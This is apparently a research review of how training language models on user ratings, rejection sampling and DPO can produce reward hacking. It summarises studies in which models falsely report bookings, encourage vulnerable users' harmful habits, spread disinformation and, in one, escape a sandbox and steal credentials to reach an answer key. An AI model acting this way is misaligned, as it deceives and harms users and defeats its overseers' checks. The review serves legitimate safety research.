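Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are artificial. The booking tool always failed, so the model never had a real success to report. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience afterwards, which could improve their later ratings. The experiments show that such behaviour can emerge from user ratings, but not how often it would in a real product.

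### Targeting a small minority

In real therapy, many people would prefer a difficult truth to approval of a habit they know is harmful. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups, one that rated encouragement highly and one that rated sound advice highly. The model could see a short profile of each user, which described those in the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and those in the second as independent.

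Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Selection would have worked against encouraging everyone, because the other 98% of users would have rated those responses low. Encouraging only the vulnerable users avoided those low ratings.

Selecting the highest scores can also give a small group a large share of the training data. Suppose developers collect 1,600 conversations, of which 32 (2%) are with vulnerable users, and mark the top 100 as positive examples. If the model gave encouragement in all 32 and they outscored the rest, 2% of the conversations would supply 32% of the positive examples.

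The model learned to target vulnerable users even when their profiles did not call them gullible. In follow-up tests, half of the users were vulnerable. When the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the model used colour preference to tell the groups apart, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more cautious. When both groups started with identical messages, the model had to work out who was vulnerable during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Removing obvious labels from user profiles would therefore not reliably prevent targeting.

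Standard tests often missed the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Training often had little effect on these scores, even when every user in training had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% had done so, the therapy model scored the same as the original. This is expected if the model misbehaves only in response to particular clues, which a general test is unlikely to contain. To detect the change, developers would have to test the model on conversations like those it trained on, which outsiders usually can't do.

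The researchers also tried mixing in safety data and filtering out harmful conversations, which helped only partly. A later section covers these remedies.

### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a much weaker form of selection, with one round and only two candidates per prompt. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source.

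For each source, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them as each of 20 personas. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the version with more votes, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. They trained on 1,024 sources per task and tested on another 1,024, using GPT-4o to check the new texts for harmful content.

In this table, the win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. The other rows give the share of texts with each problem before and after rejection sampling.

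| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | 50.1% | 56.3% |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.43% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| **Elections:** win rate | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Populist language | 26.69% → 30.01% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Disinformation | 5.70% → 6.97% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| **Social media:** win rate | 55.4% | 52.8% |
| Disinformation | 1.66% → 3.97% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% → 1.69% | 0.98% → 1.24% |

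Nine of the ten problem rates rose, but the paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama after rejection sampling, while the marketing figure comes from Llama after *text feedback*, which also trains the model to predict what each persona thought of the two versions. With rejection sampling alone, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose by only 5.7% in relative terms. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain from text feedback with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism from rejection sampling. The social media figures all come from the same model and method, Qwen after text feedback.

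Relative increases can also make small changes look large. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57%, but that was an increase from about 9 pitches to about 15 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Its win rate in sales barely changed, so any loss of honesty brought no measurable gain in sales. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to about 41, is much harder to explain by chance.

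Disinformation rose in some cases, but in Llama's social media posts it fell by about 15% in relative terms, even though the audience preferred the trained model's posts. Text feedback reduced it further, to 5.53%.

Even where disinformation rose, it explains little of the improvement in win rates. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 2.3 percentage points. If each of those extra posts won, instead of winning half the time, the overall win rate would rise by about 1.2 points, but it actually rose by 5.4. The false figures look mostly like a side effect of whatever else made the posts appealing, unlike the false booking reports, which directly earned better ratings.

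One possible cause is that audiences prefer specific details. In one example from El and Zou, the untrained model's post about a bombing gave no casualty figures. After rejection sampling, the post correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, it reported 80 dead, a number not in the article. A model that learns to include more figures has more opportunities to get them wrong. This would also help explain why the rate more than doubled. With two candidates per source, training on the winners could raise it from 1.66% to at most about 3.3%, even if the model learned perfectly and posts with false figures won every time.

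The definition of disinformation was narrow. GPT-4o looked for numbers or quantitative claims not explicitly in the source, so it could flag a true figure from elsewhere and miss an invented quotation. El and Zou compared the automatic checks with human judgements on 20 texts for each problem. Most checks agreed well with people, but the one for unsafe encouragement missed 4 of the 10 cases people identified.

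### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

El and Zou got different results when they changed the audience. The personas in the main experiment came from short biographies, and the two that the paper prints are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In a second version, each persona consisted only of age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence.

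With this audience, rejection sampling still raised both models' win rates on all three tasks. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, but unsafe encouragement and social media disinformation fell in both models. Qwen's disinformation rate fell from 2.70% to 2.38%. With the other audience, it had more than doubled.

Even the untrained models' disinformation rates differed between the two versions of the experiment. Qwen's rate was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, while Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Because the rates differed this much without any training, it is risky to interpret the smaller changes as effects of selection.

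El and Zou also tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. They showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to 38 people, who preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 56.2% of 925 choices. The simulated audience had preferred it in 55.9%. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, although the statistical test treated repeated choices by the same people as independent. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people fall for false claims, because at the measured rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would have contained a misrepresentation.

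*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found other differences between simulated and real users by comparing 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks in which an AI agent helps a user. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave consistently more positive feedback.

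A simulated user who is too easily satisfied may accept a false booking report that a real person would question, so simulations could exaggerate how quickly an exploit takes hold. Ratings can also be too uniform. If most conversations score between 8 and 9, tiny differences determine which ones enter the top sixteenth, and those differences may reflect the judge's quirks more than the conversations' quality.

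Simulations can also miss dangers. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users estimate an agent's performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups. A model can't learn to target a vulnerable group that the simulator leaves out, but it could if it were trained on real users' ratings.

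Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and programming questions. In some markets, however, the judge may be another model. El and Zou note that if people leave their shopping to AI agents, a seller's model will have to persuade those agents, and a simulated audience will be close to the real one.

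### Whether one exploit leads to others

An exploit matters more if learning it also changes how the model behaves elsewhere. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) provides the most relevant evidence for repeated rejection sampling. After expert iteration on datasets with flawed scoring rules, the model became significantly more likely to exploit scoring rules on datasets it had not trained on. Selection alone can therefore spread an exploit beyond the tasks that rewarded it, without any outside examples of cheating.

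Williams and colleagues found something similar with user ratings. Harmful behaviour carried over easily to new topics within a setting, and sometimes to other settings. The model trained to give advice also lied consistently about bookings, although it had never trained in that setting. It seems to have learned something broader than leaving out the risks of smoking or gambling.

Harmless-looking exploits left in the training data may also teach a model to use harmful ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 tasks written by a language model, each of which stated how the answer would be scored. Human checkers found that 88% of the tasks with an available exploit reliably worked as intended. After fine-tuning on exploits that did little harm, a model used exploits much more often in tasks where they would do serious harm.

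These results concern exploits leading to other exploits. *Emergent misalignment* is a wider effect in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In 2025, Anthropic reported this effect in models that had learned reward hacking on tasks it uses to train its commercial models.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce that result at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open models with online reinforcement learning on programming tasks that had three loopholes, such as ending the program early so that it appeared to pass its tests. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings.

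In another version, the prompts did not mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them. Two Olmo models learned to exploit the loopholes, but two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did not.

Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Among the Olmo models trained on the documents, the average misbehaviour rate over six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run. The researchers also ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. Compared with these runs, the larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more. The evidence was weaker for the smaller model, which had also become slightly worse behaved when trained without loopholes.

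Two of the four models became significantly more likely to misbehave after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found in its own experiment. A before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the effect of the exploits, because reading about them caused part of the change.

How far misbehaviour spreads beyond the training task may also depend on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, a common way to study emergent misalignment. GPT-4o misbehaved more on all six tests after this training, but only 2 of 12 open models showed a consistent effect, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Insecure code is not reward hacking, so these proportions may not apply to exploits learned from a judge, but the results suggest that a small model's good behaviour on such tests is weak evidence about a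 large one.

A larger experiment suggests that a model can also learn from exploits to pursue high scores for their own sake. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model at Anthropic on 80 production environments with known loopholes. They wanted to approximate what might happen if a company made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

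In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It did this even after describing one of those systems as real. The starting model never carried out unauthorised attacks in these tests. The trained model's written reasoning strongly emphasised satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

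However, the same model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and no high score to gain. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. This change is narrower than general malice and fits what OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to suit. OpenAI reports that, at some point during training, several frontier models explicitly reasoned about what the grader would reward.

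A model like this would be hard to identify with ordinary behaviour tests because its harmful behaviour depends on a cue that the tests may not include. General tests missed the targeting of vulnerable users for much the same reason. The cue in the therapy experiment was a sign that the user would reward encouragement, and here it is a sign that the model's output is being scored.

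## Rejection sampling and DPO compared

In preliminary tests with simulated users, imitation led to exploits more slowly and less reliably than KTO. But none of the experiments described here compares the number of exploits under rejection sampling and DPO in otherwise identical loops, so the comparison has to rely on studies of accuracy, diversity and over-optimisation.

A fair test would start both methods from the same model and give them the same judge, the same number of rounds and the same number of attempts per prompt. In the first round, both could learn from the same trajectories. After that, each policy has to generate its own, so only the number of trajectories can stay equal.

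The test should also compare the two policies at the same distance from the starting model. Suppose after three rounds, 20% of games end in a false claim under DPO and 5% under rejection sampling. If DPO has moved the policy twice as far, a few more rounds of rejection sampling might also reach 20%. Researchers can save many checkpoints and plot the score and real performance of each against its KL divergence from the starting model. They would still have to count exploits directly, because a rare exploit adds almost nothing to the divergence.

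### Accuracy with a reliable judge

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, come closest to such a test, though with a program that checks mathematical answers, so there was little to exploit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its accuracy over three sets of problems:

| Method | Learns from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% |
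| Iterative DPO | Pairs of answers | 48.8% |
| RAFT (rejection sampling) | Correct answers | 52.3% |
| RAFT++ | Correct answers, with limits on each update | 56.1% |
| GRPO | Correct and incorrect answers | 56.3% |

RAFT++ adds a correction for how far the policy has moved since it generated the data, and stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion. Together, these modifications changed accuracy by 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.5-point gap between plain rejection sampling and DPO. The DPO runs also used a separate codebase. DPO was ahead on olympiad problems, 39.3% to 38.6%, and most of its overall deficit came from one other problem set. These results show that rejection sampling can compete with DPO, but not which method is better in general.

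Rejection sampling also learned quickly at first, improving faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 to 200 iterations before GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's outputs are. When the model writes nearly the same answer every time, rejection sampling has few distinct answers to select from.

With REINFORCE, training on problems where every attempt had failed made the model considerably worse. Much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE came from skipping those problems, and DPO with best-and-worst pairs skips them too.

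### Learning only from successes or only from failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only on its correct answers and another only on its incorrect ones, to separate the two kinds of evidence. The training set had 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

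Training on correct answers raised pass@1 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k for k above 8. To see how both can happen, suppose a model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, and after training it always solves six and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 doubles to 60%, while its pass@16 falls from nearly 100% to 60%.

Training only on incorrect answers made pass@1 about as high and kept pass@k at or above its original level up to k = 256. This is because penalising an incorrect token moves probability to the alternatives, mostly those that were already likely, whereas reinforcing a correct token takes probability from every alternative, including other correct ones.

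Penalising failures could make exploits rarer relative to honest play, even when the judge gives the exploits full marks. Suppose each kind of closing message in the bargaining game is a single token, and that 60% of closings fail, 39.9% report a real deal and 0.1% make a false claim. Penalising a failed closing pushes the model toward the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, so the push toward an honest report is 399 times as strong as the push toward a false claim. Zhu and colleagues did not test exploits, so this is only an inference from their formula.

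DPO would not have the same effect, because every pair also has a winner. In the same simplified setting, a DPO step raises the winner's probability, lowers the loser's, and leaves the ratios between all the other options unchanged. If the winner is a false claim, DPO reinforces it directly.

Other experiments limit the case for learning from failures alone. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that correct answers reduce entropy while incorrect ones maintain it, but that training on either kind alone damaged reasoning. It concludes that negative-only training helps only certain models. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), positive-only and negative-only training worked about equally well on tasks the model was already good at, but positive-only training was consistently better on logic puzzles, where the model was weak. This makes sense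 if most of the weak model's alternatives are also wrong, since ruling out one mistake then tends to produce another.

Training on a mixture of correct and failed answers may work best. Le Roux and colleagues developed a method that gradually stops penalising failures as they become unlikely, and got the highest accuracy when correct answers had only 10% to 20% of the total weight. On school mathematics, keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with failures gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a random sample. Their method also beat positive-only training and DPO in separate comparisons. Both results rely on a judge that labels failures correctly.

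Diversity can increase or limit drift toward exploits. A policy that tries many strategies is more likely to find an exploit. But if a policy has already narrowed onto an exploit, its samples no longer include legitimate alternatives for rejection sampling or DPO to select.

### Room for drift in one round

With rejection sampling, a model that perfectly imitates the selected data can't produce an exploit more often than it appears in that data. In the best-of-16 example, this limits false claims to 1.6% after one round. DPO has no such limit when the judge always ranks the exploit first, so it can drift further in a round, though in practice it usually drifts less than it could.

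DPO has an advantage if the judge sometimes detects the exploit. Suppose the judge detects 60% of false claims and scores them 0, while the rest still score 10 and every honest game scores something in between. Best-of-16 discards the detected claims but selects each undetected one, so while false claims are rare, their share grows about 6.4-fold per round (16 × 0.4). DPO uses the detected claims as rejected examples. For every four pairs in which a false claim is preferred, there are six in which one is rejected, so training should make false claims less common.

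This protection depends on the judge catching more than half of the claims, and on its misses being random. If the judge never detects false claims about hats, for example, those claims will never appear on the rejected side. The experiments described here don't test this difference between the methods.

### The rise and fall of real performance

Over-optimisation is hard to measure with human judges, because researchers would need new ratings at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold-standard" reward model. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against those imperfect copies, and used the gold-standard model to measure real performance.

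"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. The relationship between the imperfect score and the gold-standard score was similar for both methods, so neither had a clearly better gold-standard score at a given imperfect score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the imperfect score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold-standard score.

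These results apply only indirectly to rejection sampling and DPO. The experiment used best-of-N to choose among finished answers, without training a model to imitate them, and its reinforcement learning method was not DPO.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. SLiC is a related method that stops widening the gap between the two answers once it reaches a set margin. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and size, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

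With all three methods, performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. It followed a curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in performance, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and falls to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is about 2.7 times as far in $d$ and 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. If a policy performed best at 10 nats, the formula would predict no gain at 74. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall in performance more firmly than they support this formula.

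With weak KL constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then declined. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, which generally kept the policy closer to the reference model. Correcting for summary length did not remove the over-optimisation.

The implicit reward's accuracy in ranking the pairs had almost no relationship with the quality of the summaries. The margin between preferred and rejected answers can also mislead. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 DPO settings on agents that handle airline, retail and banking tasks. One setting improved all three, another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the agent forget airline and retail skills. The margin could be large even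 when correct responses had become less probable than under the reference model. Checking whether they had become more probable was a better way to choose a checkpoint than using the margin or the ranking accuracy.

In the summarisation experiment, however, performance at first improved as the preferred summaries became less probable, and only later did performance fall. Reference models in such experiments have usually been fine-tuned on the preferred answers, so almost any change to the model makes those answers less probable. A drop in their probability is therefore a reason to inspect a checkpoint, but not always a reason to discard it.

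The experiment used GPT-4 to measure real quality, so it can't reveal exploits that also fool GPT-4. It also used a fixed dataset, without new rounds of self-play. The sources discussed here contain no matching curve for models trained by rejection sampling.

### How much selection the preference data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. In their model, the largest possible gain in real quality is at most about

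$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among the original answers, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. As long as $K$ is the smaller term, moving further can help. Beyond that point, the data no longer support further gains, and more optimisation risks making the policy worse.

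They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and used each to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The peak in real quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$. For the smallest reward models, they could not distinguish this from growth with the logarithm itself, but both fitted much better than growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

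Under this formula, each additional round of ideal best-of-16 selection adds about 2.8 nats, so the number of relevant comparisons would have to grow 16-fold per round. Three rounds would need about 1,500 comparisons, and ten would need about 400 billion. Real models copy imperfectly and would move more slowly, but a reward model that never receives new data will eventually fall behind.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, so they tested neither rejection sampling fine-tuning nor DPO. Their comparisons also contained only random errors. If the people or programs supplying the comparisons consistently accept false claims, more comparisons will only train the reward model to make the same error more reliably.

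### Two rounds of DPO with no clear exploit

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) report no consistent evidence of reward hacking in iterated DPO. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt in an existing preference dataset. A reward model compared these 16 answers with the dataset's preferred answer, and the highest-scoring one became the new preferred answer. The trained model then generated answers for a second round.

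The second-round model beat a model trained by standard DPO on 58.6% of prompts. The same reward model that had selected the training data also decided these wins, so they would include any gains from exploiting it. To check for that, the researchers ran four general tests:

| Test | Standard DPO | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.0% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 58.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
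| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.5% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 76.2% | 76.2% | 68.6% |

The second round lowered three of the four results, including a 7.6-point drop in instruction following. This looks more like a loss of ability than the largely stable performance that Kim and colleagues describe. The declines don't prove that the model learned an exploit, because it may have forgotten skills that didn't raise its reward score. Conversely, a model that had learned to exploit the reward model could still do well on a mathematics test.

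The experiment also ran for only two rounds, so it provides little evidence about longer loops. In the best-of-16 arithmetic, an exploit that started in 0.1% of trajectories became dominant only in the third round. The experiment had no rejection sampling run for comparison.

### When models train on their own unselected outputs

The most direct study of whether traits grow over many rounds did not select training outputs by score. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for people, then trained each new version on the previous version's outputs. *Idempotent* means that repeating an operation has no further effect. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of each trait from 1 to 100, based on the models' answers to 12 questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified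 if, in the fourth round or later, its rating was at least 15 points higher than in the first version with the trait.

In most of the imitation experiments, each round restarted from the original model and trained it on a fresh sample of the latest version's outputs. The traits usually persisted or faded, and they grew in only 12 of 270 runs when the training data was free-form documents. Growth was also rare and fragile with chat responses. One model became much more superstitious when the first version had trained on 24 examples of the trait, but almost completely lost the trait when the first version had trained on 26.

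Trait growth was also hard to reproduce. The researchers repeated chat runs that had amplified a trait. With the same first version but new random seeds, 43 of 170 repeats amplified it again. When they also retrained the first version, only 1 of 170 did.

This agrees with the selection arithmetic. The researchers kept outputs regardless of score, so the growth formula predicts no change except from chance and imperfect copying. Chance matters most in small samples, and some of the clearest growth came with only 30 or 40 examples per round.

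The DPO experiments added a consistent preference by pairing a preferred answer from the latest model with a rejected one from the original. Training continued from the latest model, which also became the new reference model. A 4-billion-parameter model's answers became steadily more superstitious or mystical across a wide range of settings. Contempt for people grew moderately, and a tendency to give risky financial advice barely grew. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the version just before the latest one instead of the original.

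When each DPO round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly stopped. Roe and colleagues conclude that the amplification most likely comes from continual training, which they suggest limiting. But restarting also returned the reference model to the original, and resetting the reference to the latest model each round is enough on its own to let shifts accumulate, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

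There is also reason to doubt that restarting would be enough with longer training. Suppose the only difference between the latest model and the original is how often they show the trait, and let $\rho$ be the ratio of the odds of the trait in the two models. A model that fitted these DPO pairs perfectly would have

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho^{\,1+1/\beta}\ \text{when training continues}, \qquad \rho_{\text{new}} = \rho^{\,1/\beta}\ \text{after a restart}$$

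At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponents are 11 and 10, so the two procedures hardly differ. A trait whose odds were only 10% higher than in the original model would have 2.6 times the original odds after one restarted round, and about 14,000 times after two. The actual models fell far short of this, probably because each round was a single pass through 40 to 160 pairs. That may have been too little training to rebuild the trait from scratch, whereas continual training could add to what was already there. The one exception fits this explanation. A restarted model trained on 600 pairs, with a learning rate that stayed high throughout, did show some growth, although the growth stopped after the second round.

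### Why the study does not show that rejection sampling is safe

The main imitation runs differed from the continual DPO runs in two ways besides the training loss. They restarted every round, and nothing in them favoured one output over another. These results therefore don't show that imitation is safe and DPO is not.

Further experiments partly tested the effect of restarting. When a model trained continually on its own documents, no trait grew. In chat training, one trait, hopelessness, sometimes grew, but about as often with restarts (20 of 30 repeats) as without them (16 of 30). Restarting therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason imitation rarely amplified traits.

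That leaves the lack of selection. Rejection sampling keeps outputs because they score well, and the imitation runs had no such step. If the researchers had kept only the most superstitious tenth of the outputs each round, the growth formula would predict amplification, and Ferbach and colleagues saw that kind of growth when they selected aeroplane pictures. The imitation study is best read as a control experiment for rejection sampling. It suggests that drift toward exploits comes mainly from selection, since training on a model's own outputs is usually not enough to cause it.

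Roe and colleagues also found that amplified traits tended to make imitation-trained models incoherent. One model's answers turned into strings of lucky emojis, which a developer would notice immediately. With continual DPO, answers stayed more coherent, though sentences became much shorter. Incoherence as a warning sign offers little protection against exploits, because a judge can also reward coherence. Even among the imitation runs, some flattering models stayed fluent while endorsing dangerous plans, and a false report of a successful booking can be well written.

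### The state of the comparison

| | Shown by experiments | Inferred | No head-to-head test yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | With a reliable checker, rejection sampling reached 52.3% and DPO 48.8% | Details of the implementation matter about as much as the choice of method | The same comparison with a flawed judge |
| **Diversity** | Training only on correct answers narrows what a model produces | DPO may preserve more variety by using failures | Diversity after several rounds of each method |
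| **Over-optimisation** | Performance rises and falls under DPO, and under best-of-N selection without training | Models that imitate best-of-N should follow a similar curve | Both methods at equal KL divergence |
| **Growth over rounds** | Traits rarely grow through unselected imitation and often grow through continual DPO | Selection by score would also amplify traits through imitation | Both methods with the same judge, starting model and restarts |
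| **Exploits** | Simulated users' ratings led to exploits with KTO and, in preliminary tests, with imitation | DPO can drift further in one round, but can learn from exploits that the judge catches | Exploit rates from the same first-round trajectories |

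## Changes to the loop that limit drift

Developers can limit drift by changing other parts of the loop, since the choice between rejection sampling and DPO does not reliably prevent exploits. Before scoring begins, it helps to vary the model's partners and check model-written tasks. The other changes affect how developers score trajectories, select among them and train on the selected ones. Most of the evidence comes from online reinforcement learning, and some of it does not apply to training in separate rounds.

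### Refreshing the judge

Meta's developers kept collecting new comparisons for Llama 2 because a reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes. Developers can refresh any judge by collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers in every round and retraining the judge on them. If the policy has found an exploit, the new comparisons will probably include examples of it, and the judge can learn to give lower scores to answers that use it.

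Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a small policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human raters and defined true quality. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on its choices, then optimised the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. They tested three design choices, most of them with eight random seeds:

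| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the judge | All rounds pooled, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or the newest round only | Pooling was clearly best, and the sample was only slightly better than the newest round |
| Judge used for training | The newest, or a combination of all judges so far | Little difference with 70-million-parameter judges, but combinations came close to pooling with 160 million |
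| Starting policy | The original model, the latest policy, or a blend | The original was most robust, and the latest was worst |

In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score at that distance, regardless of which comparisons the judge was trained on. The gap between the judge's score and true quality narrowed from round to round. But most of the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every design.

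Pooling probably helped mainly by providing more data. By the fourth round, the pooled judge had about four times as many comparisons as the others, whereas a fixed-size sample from all rounds helped little. Pooling requires a new batch of labels every round, and the judge's training set keeps growing.

No answer could fool the simulated raters, because the model that labelled the comparisons also defined true quality. When an answer fools real raters, the new judge learns their errors from the fresh comparisons.

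Retraining the reward model between rounds can also be too slow. *CoRe* (2026), which trains video generators, found that a generator could exploit a fixed reward model within a few hundred updates, raising its score while picture quality fell. CoRe therefore keeps updating the reward model as the generator trains, using real videos and the generator's newest samples.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds written rules instead of new labels. A language model reads the answers that training is reinforcing and adds a description of any new exploit to a list of behaviours to penalise. A judge checks later answers against the current list. Developers can read this list, unlike a reward model's weights, but the method only works for exploits that the language model recognises.

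The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a judge that keep adapting to each other may settle on a new exploit that is harder to see. It also concludes that a model's own reward signals often fail to produce a reliable judge, so training still needs some human preference data from outside the loop.

Refreshing the judge should also work with rejection sampling and DPO, because it changes the scores before either method uses them. Developers would label some of the round's trajectories, retrain the judge and rescore everything, including any trajectories kept from earlier rounds, before selecting training data. Otherwise, a false claim that passed in the first round would stay in the training pool even if the retrained judge would reject it. Wolf and colleagues tested only PPO, so how much refreshing would help the other methods is unknown.

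### Pessimistic and combined judges

A pessimistic judge gives a high score only when the preference data clearly support it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model $r$ and fine-tune it to minimise

$$V_r(\text{best-of-}n) - V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

Here $V_r$ is the average score that the judge gives to a policy's answers, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the judge's error on the human comparisons. To reduce the first term, the judge has to lower its scores for the answers it would pick out of $n$ attempts. The error term rises if it lowers the scores of answers that people preferred. An answer that scores highly only because the data contain little information about it therefore loses most of its advantage.

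They tested this on summarisation with models of 1 billion parameters. A separate 32-billion-parameter model compared the results with summaries written by people. When they used best-of-n to choose among finished summaries, without training a policy, the win rates were:

| Attempts per text | Ordinary judge | Pessimistic judge |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
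| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

The pessimistic judge was better throughout, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6. The ordinary judge's results did not get worse with more attempts, so over this range there was no over-optimisation to prevent.

PPO was a harder test. With no KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary judge won only 7.2% of comparisons, while the one trained on the pessimistic judge won 40.8%. But with a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary judge won 40.2%, so pessimism could replace this existing protection but barely improved on it. Using both lowered the win rate to 36.0%.

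A pessimistic judge helps most when the data contain few examples of an exploit. If raters consistently preferred false claims, the error term would keep those claims' scores high.

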